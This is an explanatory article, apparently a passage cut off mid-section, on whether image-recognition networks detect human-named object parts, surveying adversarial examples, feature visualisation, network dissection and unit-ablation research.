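# Do image-recognition networks see whiskers? High-level features and non-robust features in deep networks

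## What does it mean to say that a network recognises a cat by its whiskers?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes the pixel values of an image and computes a score for every category on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "lorry". Its answer is the category with the highest score. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules that lead from pixels to scores. It adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the program classifies most of a collection of labelled photographs correctly. These networks became the dominant method in computer vision after 2012. Newer designs such as the transformer have since replaced them in some uses, but much of what researchers know about how machines classify images comes from convolutional networks.

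Nobody wrote the rules an image-recognition network uses to identify a cat, so people want to know what they are. The usual explanation is that the network detects edges first, then textures, then parts such as whiskers and ears, and finally the whole cat. This explanation is appealing and partly true. But in 2019, Communications of the ACM reported, a group at MIT that included Andrew Ilyas found that networks also rely on faint patterns that people ignore or cannot perceive. These patterns predict the correct label well, but tiny changes to the pixels can disguise them. The usual explanation includes several claims, and whether the finding contradicts it depends on which claim is meant.

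### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer applies filters to these grids. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Suppose a three-by-three filter on a single grid has −1, 0, 1 in each row. Over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over an evenly grey patch it is 0, and over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right it is −3. The filter therefore gives a high sum at vertical edges where the dark side is on the left. The network then replaces negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers could compute only what a single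 layer of weighted sums can.

The results for one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map, and each number in the map is the output of one unit. ("Unit" can also mean the whole map, also called a channel.) The filter uses the same weights at every position because a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Pooling layers then shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so a slight shift of the pattern makes little difference. Each later set of filters slides over the maps from the layer before it instead of over the pixels.

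With each layer, a unit's receptive field grows. This is the region of the original image that can affect the unit's output. For a network with a single path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width as

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions by which the window in layer $i$ moves at a time. Three layers of three-wide filters with stride 1 give a field of 7 pixels. Put a pooling layer of width 2 and stride 2 after each of the first two, and the field becomes 18 pixels wide. These widths are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence within the field follows a bell curve, so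 that the part that really counts is only a fraction of the whole.

At the top, the network has turned the image into a list of numbers $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the last hidden layer. The score for each class is a weighted sum of that list:

$$\text{score}_{\text{cat}} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n + b$$

with a different set of weights for "dog", and another for "lorry". LeCun and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog. The network's score for "Samoyed" is 16, for "papillon" 5.7, for "Pomeranian" 2.7 and for "white wolf" only 0.4. A last function, the softmax, converts scores into percentages that sum to 100, and people read these as the network's confidence. They sum to 100 whatever the image contains, so a photograph of nothing on the list still gets a label.

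In the simplest version of the whisker explanation, $h_7$ is large whenever the photograph contains whiskers and near zero otherwise, and it has a large positive weight in the sum that gives the cat score. Whiskers then raise the cat score, and painting them out lowers it. If real networks worked like this, anyone could explain the decision by looking at the weights.

### What training rewards

The weights start out random. For a small batch of labelled images, the training procedure computes the scores, measures the error, and works out for each weight how much the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, takes another batch, and continues until the average error stops falling. In symbols, standard training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

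$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the error (or "loss"), and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the data. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set, images that played no part in training.

Researchers in this field constantly use two collections of images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each only 32 pixels square, in ten classes, one of which is "cat". The version of ImageNet used for competitions has about a million photographs from the web in 1,000 classes. Convolutional networks became well known in 2012, when they nearly halved the error rate of the best rival methods on ImageNet.

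The formula above has no term for whiskers, so the network can use any property of the pixels that lowers the average error, whether or not people have a word for it.

### Edges, textures, parts, objects

The staged picture is older than deep learning. In the 1950s and 1960s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they named simple cells, responded most strongly to a straight edge at one orientation and one place. Others, which they named complex cells, responded to such an edge anywhere within a larger region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a cascade of the two types could recognise patterns. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima turned this suggestion into a computer model, the neocognitron, which alternated layers that pick out local patterns with layers that tolerate small shifts. Convolution and pooling play much the same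 two roles today. The neocognitron lacked a way to train all its layers together from labelled examples.

LeCun and colleagues gave the best-known modern statement of this picture. The first layer typically represents edges at particular orientations and places, and the second detects motifs, which are particular arrangements of edges. The third "may assemble motifs into larger combinations" that correspond to parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of those parts. These hedges tend to be dropped when others repeat the account. *A deep learning framework for identifying Alzheimer's disease using fMRI-based brain network*, an applied medical paper, states without qualification that lower layers learn edges and textures while deeper layers learn shapes and structural components.

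In images, edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects, and LeCun and colleagues argue that a layered network can exploit this structure. This is a reason to expect that a hierarchy of parts would be a good solution, but it does not establish that training finds that solution and no other. They also cite a comparison with monkeys, in which the activity of high-level units in a network accounted for half of the variance in the responses of random sets of 160 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The resemblance is striking, but it does not show what either the units or the neurons respond to. People sometimes offer the growth of the receptive field as further support, but a network with random weights has the same receptive fields as a trained one. Later layers certainly respond to larger regions of the image, but only experiments can settle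 whether they also represent more meaningful features.

A further argument, often left unstated, is that people recognise cats using concepts such as "ear" and "whisker", networks now do the same job, and so networks must have acquired the same concepts. Freiesleben (2023) sets out and questions this reasoning in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Freiesleben and König (2023) cast further doubt on it in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, arguing that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and that they face many different tasks, whereas a network in training doesn't communicate with anyone and often has a single task, for which a shortcut may be enough.

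### Four claims in one

Freiesleben divides the popular account into three assumptions: that networks work well, that they learn human concepts, and that they represent those concepts in single units. It helps to add a fourth, about what the output depends on, because it is the one that matters most to anybody who wants an explanation. For the cat, the claims are these:

1. The network classifies well: it gives the label "cat" to new photographs of cats and withholds it from other things.
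2. It uses properties that people use, whiskers and ears among them.
3. It holds these properties in separate units, so that there is a whisker unit and an ear unit.
4. The label depends on these properties, and not to any great extent on others.

The first claim is hardly in dispute for ordinary test images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network by the standard method, and it reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But good accuracy is little evidence for the other claims. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It might use the shape that defines each object, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It might use cues that are just as reliable but that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters. Or it might use accidents of the collection, such as the backgrounds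 in the photographs. Freiesleben cites a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. All four strategies could score well on a test set drawn from the same collection.

A network can use whiskers to choose a label without having a whisker unit. It might spread the information over fifty units, each of which also responds to grass or wire. Conversely, a unit might respond to whiskers every time but have such small outgoing weights that deleting it changes nothing. Freiesleben therefore says that a part of a network represents a concept only if the part becomes active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the part changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Pictures of what activates a unit are a popular kind of evidence, but they bear only on the first condition.

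The fourth claim could still be false of a network that meets both requirements for whiskers, if some pattern in the fur affected its classification more than the whiskers did. It would then be true that "the network saw whiskers", but someone relying on that statement would predict the network's behaviour badly.

### What "feature" means

The question is confusing partly because the word "feature" has several meanings. In ordinary speech, a cat's features are the parts of it that people name, such as its whiskers, ears and tail. Engineers who inspect a network often use "feature" to mean whatever a single unit responds to.

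A third use treats a feature as a direction in a layer. If a layer has 500 units, its response to an image is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space that involves many units at once. Freiesleben describes a method of Kim and colleagues for finding such a direction. The experimenter collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that do not, records the layer's response to each, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of responses. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the "concept vector". If moving a response along it changes the prediction, the concept influences the network. The result depends on which images are collected. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the vector for "basketball" may instead represent "orange".

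From here on, "feature" has its broadest meaning, which includes the last two. A feature is any function from an image to a number that a classifier can use. The output of a unit is a feature, and so is the position of a layer's response along a chosen direction. Other examples are the average blueness of the top third of a photograph and the degree to which an image matches a fixed pattern of faint speckle that would look like dust on the lens. Whiskers are a part, not a feature in this sense, although a function that reliably measured how much whisker a photograph contained would be a feature. Networks trivially learn features under this definition, so the useful questions are which functions they learn and whether any of them track the parts that people name.

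### The panda and the gibbon

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make a network classify a yellow school bus as an ostrich. An image deliberately altered in this way to make a network misclassify it is called an adversarial example. The most famous one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that an ImageNet network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint pattern that resembles coloured static. The network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. No value in the image changed by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

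Their method reuses the machinery of training. Training computes how the error changes with each weight. The attack holds the weights fixed, computes how the error changes with each pixel value, and then moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction makes the error larger:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

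Goodfellow and colleagues use a single weighted sum to explain why such tiny changes are enough. If the sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, then moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that matches the sign of its weight raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the sum rises by about 1,054$m$, roughly as much as changing a thousand inputs by a full unit each. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

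Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has far less effect on a network's output, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested training with each on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images. Adding random noise to the training images hardly helped, and in one version the network still misclassified 86.2%. Training on adversarial images lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

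Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks with excellent test-set results have not learned the concepts that determine the correct label, but have built a "Potemkin village" that works on natural images and fails elsewhere. Freiesleben similarly objects that even if some texture on the panda counts as evidence for "gibbon", the animal's shape ought to outweigh it.

The panda example counts against the fourth claim. The panda's black eye patches are as visible after the attack as before, so a change in them cannot explain the new label. It is less clear whether the example counts against the second claim, since the eye patches may well have contributed to the score but been outweighed by something else. The example does not show what that was. It might be an accident of the weights that has nothing to do with pandas or gibbons. Ilyas suggested to Communications of the ACM that it might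 instead be a pattern that does indicate the class, but so faintly that a small change can hide it or make it resemble the pattern of another class. Such a pattern is, roughly, a non-robust feature, whereas a dog's floppy ear still indicates "dog" after an equally small change.

### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

To study these attacks, researchers have to limit how much an attacker may change an image. This limit, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, is measured with a norm, a rule for calculating the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot if the rest barely change. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 on a colour scale of 0 to 255.

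A budget is only a rough measure of whether people can see a difference. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, though many of its values may have changed by far more than 8. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every value by more than half of its range can turn any image into uniform grey.

The attack that they made standard is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It replaces the single step of Goodfellow and colleagues with many smaller ones:

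1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute how the error changes with each pixel value, and move every value one small step in the direction that increases the error.
3. Wherever the total change now exceeds the budget, clip it back to the limit. Return to step 2.

In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training runs, PGD took seven steps of size 2. These could move a value 14 levels from where it began, so clipping was needed to keep the change within the budget. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within that budget. To test PGD, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the errors it reached were all very similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better.

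Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the budget allows. The inner maximum is over the attacker's choice of $\delta$, and the outer minimum is over the trainer's choice of weights. In practice, the procedure runs PGD on each image in the batch, then updates the weights as usual on the altered images with their original labels. The attack depends on the current weights, so it must be run again each time an image is used. Mądry and colleagues also found that the method needs large networks. Small ones sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

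The results on CIFAR-10 were a real improvement, though the paper calls them far from satisfactory. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of the test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, and 86.0% when the images had been altered to fool a copy of the network with standard training. On unaltered images its accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the network with standard training. Communications of the ACM attributes this kind of loss to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely to cope with new ones. Ilyas gave the magazine a different explanation, that adversarial training forces the network to ignore information that would have helped it classify images.

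## What is the evidence that networks detect object parts?

The panda example leaves open whether networks detect the parts that people would name, and whether they have a separate unit for each. Most of the evidence concerns what makes a unit respond, and a smaller amount comes from removing units and recording the errors the network then makes. These correspond to Freiesleben's two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept, the first of which is much easier to meet than the second.

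### Tracing a response back to the photograph

You can view a first-layer filter as an image and see that it matches, say, a slanting edge. The weights of a fourth-layer filter are hard to interpret on their own because they act on the outputs of the third layer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) addressed this problem by running a network in reverse. They had trained the eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

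"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" describes a method for tracing a network's response to a photograph back to the pixels. The method picks one response in one layer, sets every other response in that layer to zero, and works back down through the layers. Where the network applied a filter, the method applies the same filter flipped. Where the network pooled, the method puts the largest value back in its original position, which was recorded on the way up. At each step it sets negative values to zero, as the network itself does. The result is a fragment of the photograph showing the structures that contributed most to the response.

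*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) presents the nine strongest responses of randomly selected feature maps over a large set of test photographs, with each response projected back into pixels to show the pattern that caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh and to printed text, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in various poses, including keyboards and dogs. This is very close to the popular account of edges, textures, parts and objects. The projections also corrected some natural mistakes. For example, the nine photographs that most strongly activated one layer 5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

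The method has weaknesses. It shows only a unit's nine strongest responses, and a unit that responds most strongly to dog faces may respond more weakly to many other things. The recorded positions come from one photograph, so some of the likeness to a dog's face comes from the photograph and not from the unit. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) adds that the backward pass does not compute a true gradient, and that it produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of another network.

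Zeiler and Fergus also ran a test that needs no projection. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the scores changed. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell steeply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in layer 5 responded to the lettering on the car, but the label depended most on the wheel. In a third photograph, the most active map responded to faces, but the label depended on a dog. So in two of their three examples, the most active feature map did not show which part of the image decided the label.

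Zeiler and Fergus's last experiment comes closest to a test for whiskers. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the same part of the face in each, and checked whether the network's internal response changed in the same way every time. Their measure counts how often the changes differ in sign between two dogs, so a lower number means more agreement. In layer 5 it was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for patches masked at random. The network therefore responded to one dog's eye somewhat as it did to another's, although its training labels did not mark eyes. By layer 7 the difference had almost gone (0.068 to 0.069 for the parts, 0.073 for random patches), and Zeiler and Fergus suggest that this is because the top layers distinguish between breeds. Five dogs is a very small sample, but the experiment at least tests a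 part by hiding it.

### The cat neuron

The best-known single unit came from a network trained without labels. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reconstruct the frames from its own internal responses, with a penalty for having many units active at once. The network was not convolutional, since its filters could differ between positions. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

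"Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" tested whether any single unit in a trained network could tell cat faces from other images. Each unit was tested at 20 thresholds, with any response above the threshold counted as "cat", and its best accuracy was kept. The test set had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, so always answering "no" would be 64.8% accurate. The best unit reached 74.8%, while the best of 100,000 simple filters, which were patches cut from the training images, reached 67.2%.

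The cat neuron is thus much weaker than its reputation suggests. It misclassified one image in four, and its accuracy was ten percentage points higher than that of always answering "no". The researchers also chose the unit and its threshold on the same images they used to score it, which inflates its measured accuracy. But they reported that the best unit in the same network before training, chosen the same way, reached only 66.0%, so lucky selection explains little of the gain.

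A unit for human faces in the same network did better, with 81.7% accuracy. When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard program found a face and trained the network again, the best unit reached only 72.5%, about the level of the simple filters. This is fairly strong evidence that the unit learned to detect faces from the faces in the training data. It shows that a network can learn a category people use without being given labels for it. But the category was the whole face, and the experiment did not test whether the network detected parts such as whiskers or ears as an intermediate step.

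### Images computed to excite a unit

Photographs that excite a unit always contain several things at once, so they cannot show which of these the unit responds to. Activation maximisation avoids the problem by computing an image from scratch. The procedure resembles the attack on the panda with a different target. It starts from random noise, holds the weights fixed, works out how the unit's response changes with each pixel value, moves the pixels so as to raise the response, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for

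$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\;\big[a_u(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a_u(x)$ is the response of unit $u$ to image $x$, $R$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The method fails without the penalty. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that unrestricted optimisation produces a picture full of fine, meaningless-looking patterns to which the unit responds strongly, and that these patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples. There are three usual remedies. One is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image at every step, but this also discourages legitimate edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The third is to search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most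 realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generative model. Critics could object that all three remedies hide non-robust features.

A single computed image can also suggest the wrong feature. For one unit in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The article also shows several images computed together for this unit, with an extra term that rewards differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had fur. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat. This case is awkward for the whisker explanation because the first image looked like a body part, but the unit responded mostly to a texture.

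Freiesleben also objects that the result varies with the starting noise and the exact objective, so no one image is representative of the unit, and that people interpreting these strange, ambiguous pictures tend to find concepts they already have. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which a unit's computed image shows an arbitrary picture that has nothing to do with the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs. This is possible because computed images look so unlike photographs that a network can treat the two differently. These rigged networks show that a computed image needs support from other evidence, although they don't prove that images from ordinary networks are misleading in the same way.

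### Curves, dog heads and cars

The most determined attempt to provide that evidence is the "circuits" work on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features, which they take to be directions in a layer, are the basic parts of a network, and that the weights between features form circuits that people can read as small algorithms. They called their claims speculative and began by defending a simple feature, found in some units in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation.

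The researchers offered seven arguments that these units detect curves, which together cover most of the gaps in the methods above. Activation maximisation produces curves. The photographs that excite the units contain curves, and so do the artificial drawings. When someone rotates a photograph, one unit's response fades and the next unit in the family takes over. The incoming weights add up simpler curve responses from earlier layers along the path of the curve, and the units that receive the output detect circles, spirals and similar shapes. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand according to their own account of the algorithm, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these handmade units approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

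Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined one of the units in detail. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in the wrong orientation and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. The strong responses were almost all to curves, but most of the time the unit responds weakly or not at all. When the researchers weighted each level of response by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, and they did find subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. A sceptic could still doubt that these errors and noisy images account for so large a share.

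In their tests with artificial drawings, a simple curve could push the unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average, but a barely visible change in the curve's angle or bend could then move the response by several standard deviations. The researchers describe the units as "fragile and non-robust", and they found the same problem as early as the second layer. This unit has perhaps the best claim to a human name, yet a tiny change to the image can disturb it, so a unit that people can name is not necessarily robust.

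Further up the network, Olah and colleagues describe a four-layer circuit for dog heads, with one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later unit combines them to respond to heads facing either way. The circuit assembles a head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and the position of the parts matters. In units that detect a head with a neck, for example, the head has to be on the correct side. This surprised the researchers, because a network could have detected eyes and fur in any arrangement. The circuit is the best evidence in the literature for the staged picture that LeCun and colleagues described, but it is weaker than the evidence for curves. At the time of writing, the group had not yet tested its account of the dog-head circuit by editing the weights.

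The same network contains a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car response over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, and no unit detects only cars. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap and interfere. They suggest that it frees units for other uses and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

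They also use superposition to explain units that respond to several unrelated things. The most discussed of these, unit 55 in a layer called mixed4e, is the closest thing to a whisker unit in this literature. According to Olah and colleagues, it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the computed images show that it is activated by a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *Feature Visualization* had described the same unit as responding to cats, foxes and cars. Freiesleben, interpreting three computed images of what appears to be this unit, names cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. The descriptions agree on cats and cars but differ on legs, foxes and bees, which suggests that much of the rest depends on the interpreter.

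### Measuring the overlap

To take personal judgement out of the matter, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with labels that people had already drawn. They assembled a collection of images in which nearly every pixel carries labels such as "cat", "leg", "wood" or "black", about 1,200 concepts in all. For each unit they set a threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and they highlighted those positions in the images. The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the intersection over union:

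$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of pixels that unit $k$ highlights across all the images, and $L_c$ is the set of pixels that people labelled $c$.

Suppose people have labelled 12,000 pixels "ear", and a unit highlights 8,000 pixels, 4,000 of which lie on ears. Together the two sets cover 12,000 + 8,000 − 4,000 = 16,000 pixels, so the score is 4,000 / 16,000 = 0.25. Half of what the unit highlights is ear, and it highlights a third of the pixels labelled "ear". The paper counts any unit that scores above 0.04 as a detector, so by its standard this is an excellent ear detector. If the unit and the label each covered 10,000 pixels, an overlap of only 770 would be enough, even though 92% of what the unit highlighted would not be ear.

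With this threshold, Bau and colleagues' results matched the popular picture. In AlexNet, the network that made convolutional networks famous in 2012, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. They also showed people 15 image patches that excited a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among the fifth-layer units that people could interpret (194 of 256), raters accepted the method's label for 71% and labels written by other people for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

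Single units in AlexNet's fifth layer are easier to interpret than random mixtures of them, contrary to what earlier work had suggested about units in networks. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 responses, so that every new "unit" was a blend of all the old ones, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training therefore tends to line some concepts up with individual units rather than with arbitrary directions. But the rotation destroys no information. A network whose next layer undoes it gives exactly the same answers as before, so interpretable units are not necessary for classifying well.

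Freiesleben finds the numbers unimpressive. The paper gives no justification for its threshold of 0.04, and its best examples score only about 0.3. Even in the ResNet network, which has the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold. About three quarters of the concepts match no unit, while others match many, with up to 37 units for "airplane". If the popular picture is that each concept has its own unit, these results plainly don't fit it.

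Part of this criticism is too harsh, because a unit can score low even when its detections are correct. Suppose that airplanes fill 5% of the pixels and a unit highlights 0.5%, all of them on airplanes. The unit makes no false detections, yet its score is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. A unit that responds only to the nose or tail of an airplane will score badly as an airplane detector however reliable it is. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report an example in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene, with labels that included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". One of its units scored just 0.09 for "airplane". Yet when they used the unit's peak response to classify ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, it separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing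 would give 50%.

The same study counted concepts in VGG-16's later layers. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, the highest number of parts in any layer. Parts therefore peak before whole objects, as the staged picture requires, but only by a small margin, and the same layers contain both kinds of detector.

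### Concept directions and transfer learning

A direction in a layer may be a better place to look for whiskers than a single unit, and the concept vectors of Kim and colleagues can be used to test for one. Finding such a vector proves little by itself, because in a layer of 500 units a flat boundary can separate almost any 100 images from any other 100, whatever they show. The important test is whether moving the layer's response along the vector changes the score for a class.

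According to Freiesleben, Kim and colleagues used this method to find that a network trained on ImageNet relied on the colours red, yellow and blue to recognise fire engines, and that another network relied on gender to recognise aprons, which it associated with women. Freiesleben takes results like these as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. They also come closer to meeting his second condition than any picture of what activates a unit, because they concern a concept's effect on the prediction. The method's main limitation is that experimenters can test only concepts they can collect pictures of, so it would miss a pattern that a network relies on but nobody has noticed.

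Transfer learning also provides evidence. Engineers routinely take a network trained for one task, keep most of its layers, and retrain the rest for a new task with far fewer images. Features that were only accidents of the first image collection would not help with the new task. Zeiler and Fergus kept everything except the final classifier of their ImageNet network and beat the best previous results on Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two other collections of object photographs. Le and colleagues first trained their network without labels and then trained it to sort ImageNet into 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for the same network starting from random weights.

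Still, a feature can be general without being one that people have a name for. A network could use the texture of knitted wool in many tasks that involve clothing without detecting sleeves. To test whether being general and having a name are related, Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layers of several networks to classify human actions. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better. The correlation is suggestive, but the network that did best had fewer object detectors than a version of the same network trained on scenes.

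### Removing units

This evidence mostly concerns what units and directions respond to. Freiesleben's second condition requires further evidence about what happens when a unit is removed. He says a network whose units meet both conditions would persuade him.

An experimenter can remove a unit from a network by forcing its output to zero. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Earlier experiments had found that removing a unit hardly affects accuracy, even when the unit responds very selectively to one class, and Zhou and colleagues found the same for accuracy over all classes. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms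 by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, though this is a generous measure because it uses only the most affected of the 365 classes for each unit.

Freiesleben reads the same work as showing small losses. He puts the average loss for a class at about 8%, treats the waterfalls as an extreme case, and infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably reduce ResNet's ability to detect airplanes only slightly. This inference is a guess, and it conflicts with another experiment in the same paper, in which Zhou and colleagues removed the units that mattered most to a class one after another. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing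 the same number of units at random made almost no difference. When several units carry similar information, removing one may have little effect because the others make up for it, but removing the whole group may still lower accuracy a lot.

In a 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed recognition of a given class. For "ski resort", the top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed sets of units and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes and how well it did over all 365 classes.

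| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts left the network barely able to tell a ski resort from anything else, but hardly changed its overall accuracy. When only those 20 were kept, it could still recognise ski resorts nearly as well as before. The pattern held across the other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6%. The researchers ranked the units on the training images and measured the effects on other images, so the result does not come from choosing and testing units on the same data.

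This experiment answers the objection that units do not matter. It does not fully meet Freiesleben's condition, because the researchers chose the units for their effect on accuracy and looked up the matching concepts afterwards. A direct test would start from a concept such as "snow", remove every unit that matches it, and check whether the network could no longer use snow but could still use almost all other concepts.

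Bau and colleagues did switch units on and off in a different type of network, one that generates pictures instead of classifying them. When they removed 20 units that matched "tree" from a network that draws churches, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared and the rest of the scene stayed in place, with walls appearing where trees had hidden them. When they switched on 20 "door" units, the network drew a door in sensible positions, such as where there had been a window, but not in the sky. Freiesleben thinks networks of this kind are more likely than classifiers to represent human concepts, because producing a convincing church requires more than telling a church from a barn. If so, these results are limited evidence about what classifiers represent.

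### Networks without cat units

Leavitt and Morcos, two researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory, approached the question from the side of training. If units that respond to a single class are important, a network prevented from forming them should do worse. Zhou and colleagues give the usual measure of how selective a unit is:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{class}} - \bar a_{\text{others}}}{\bar a_{\text{class}} + \bar a_{\text{others}}}$$

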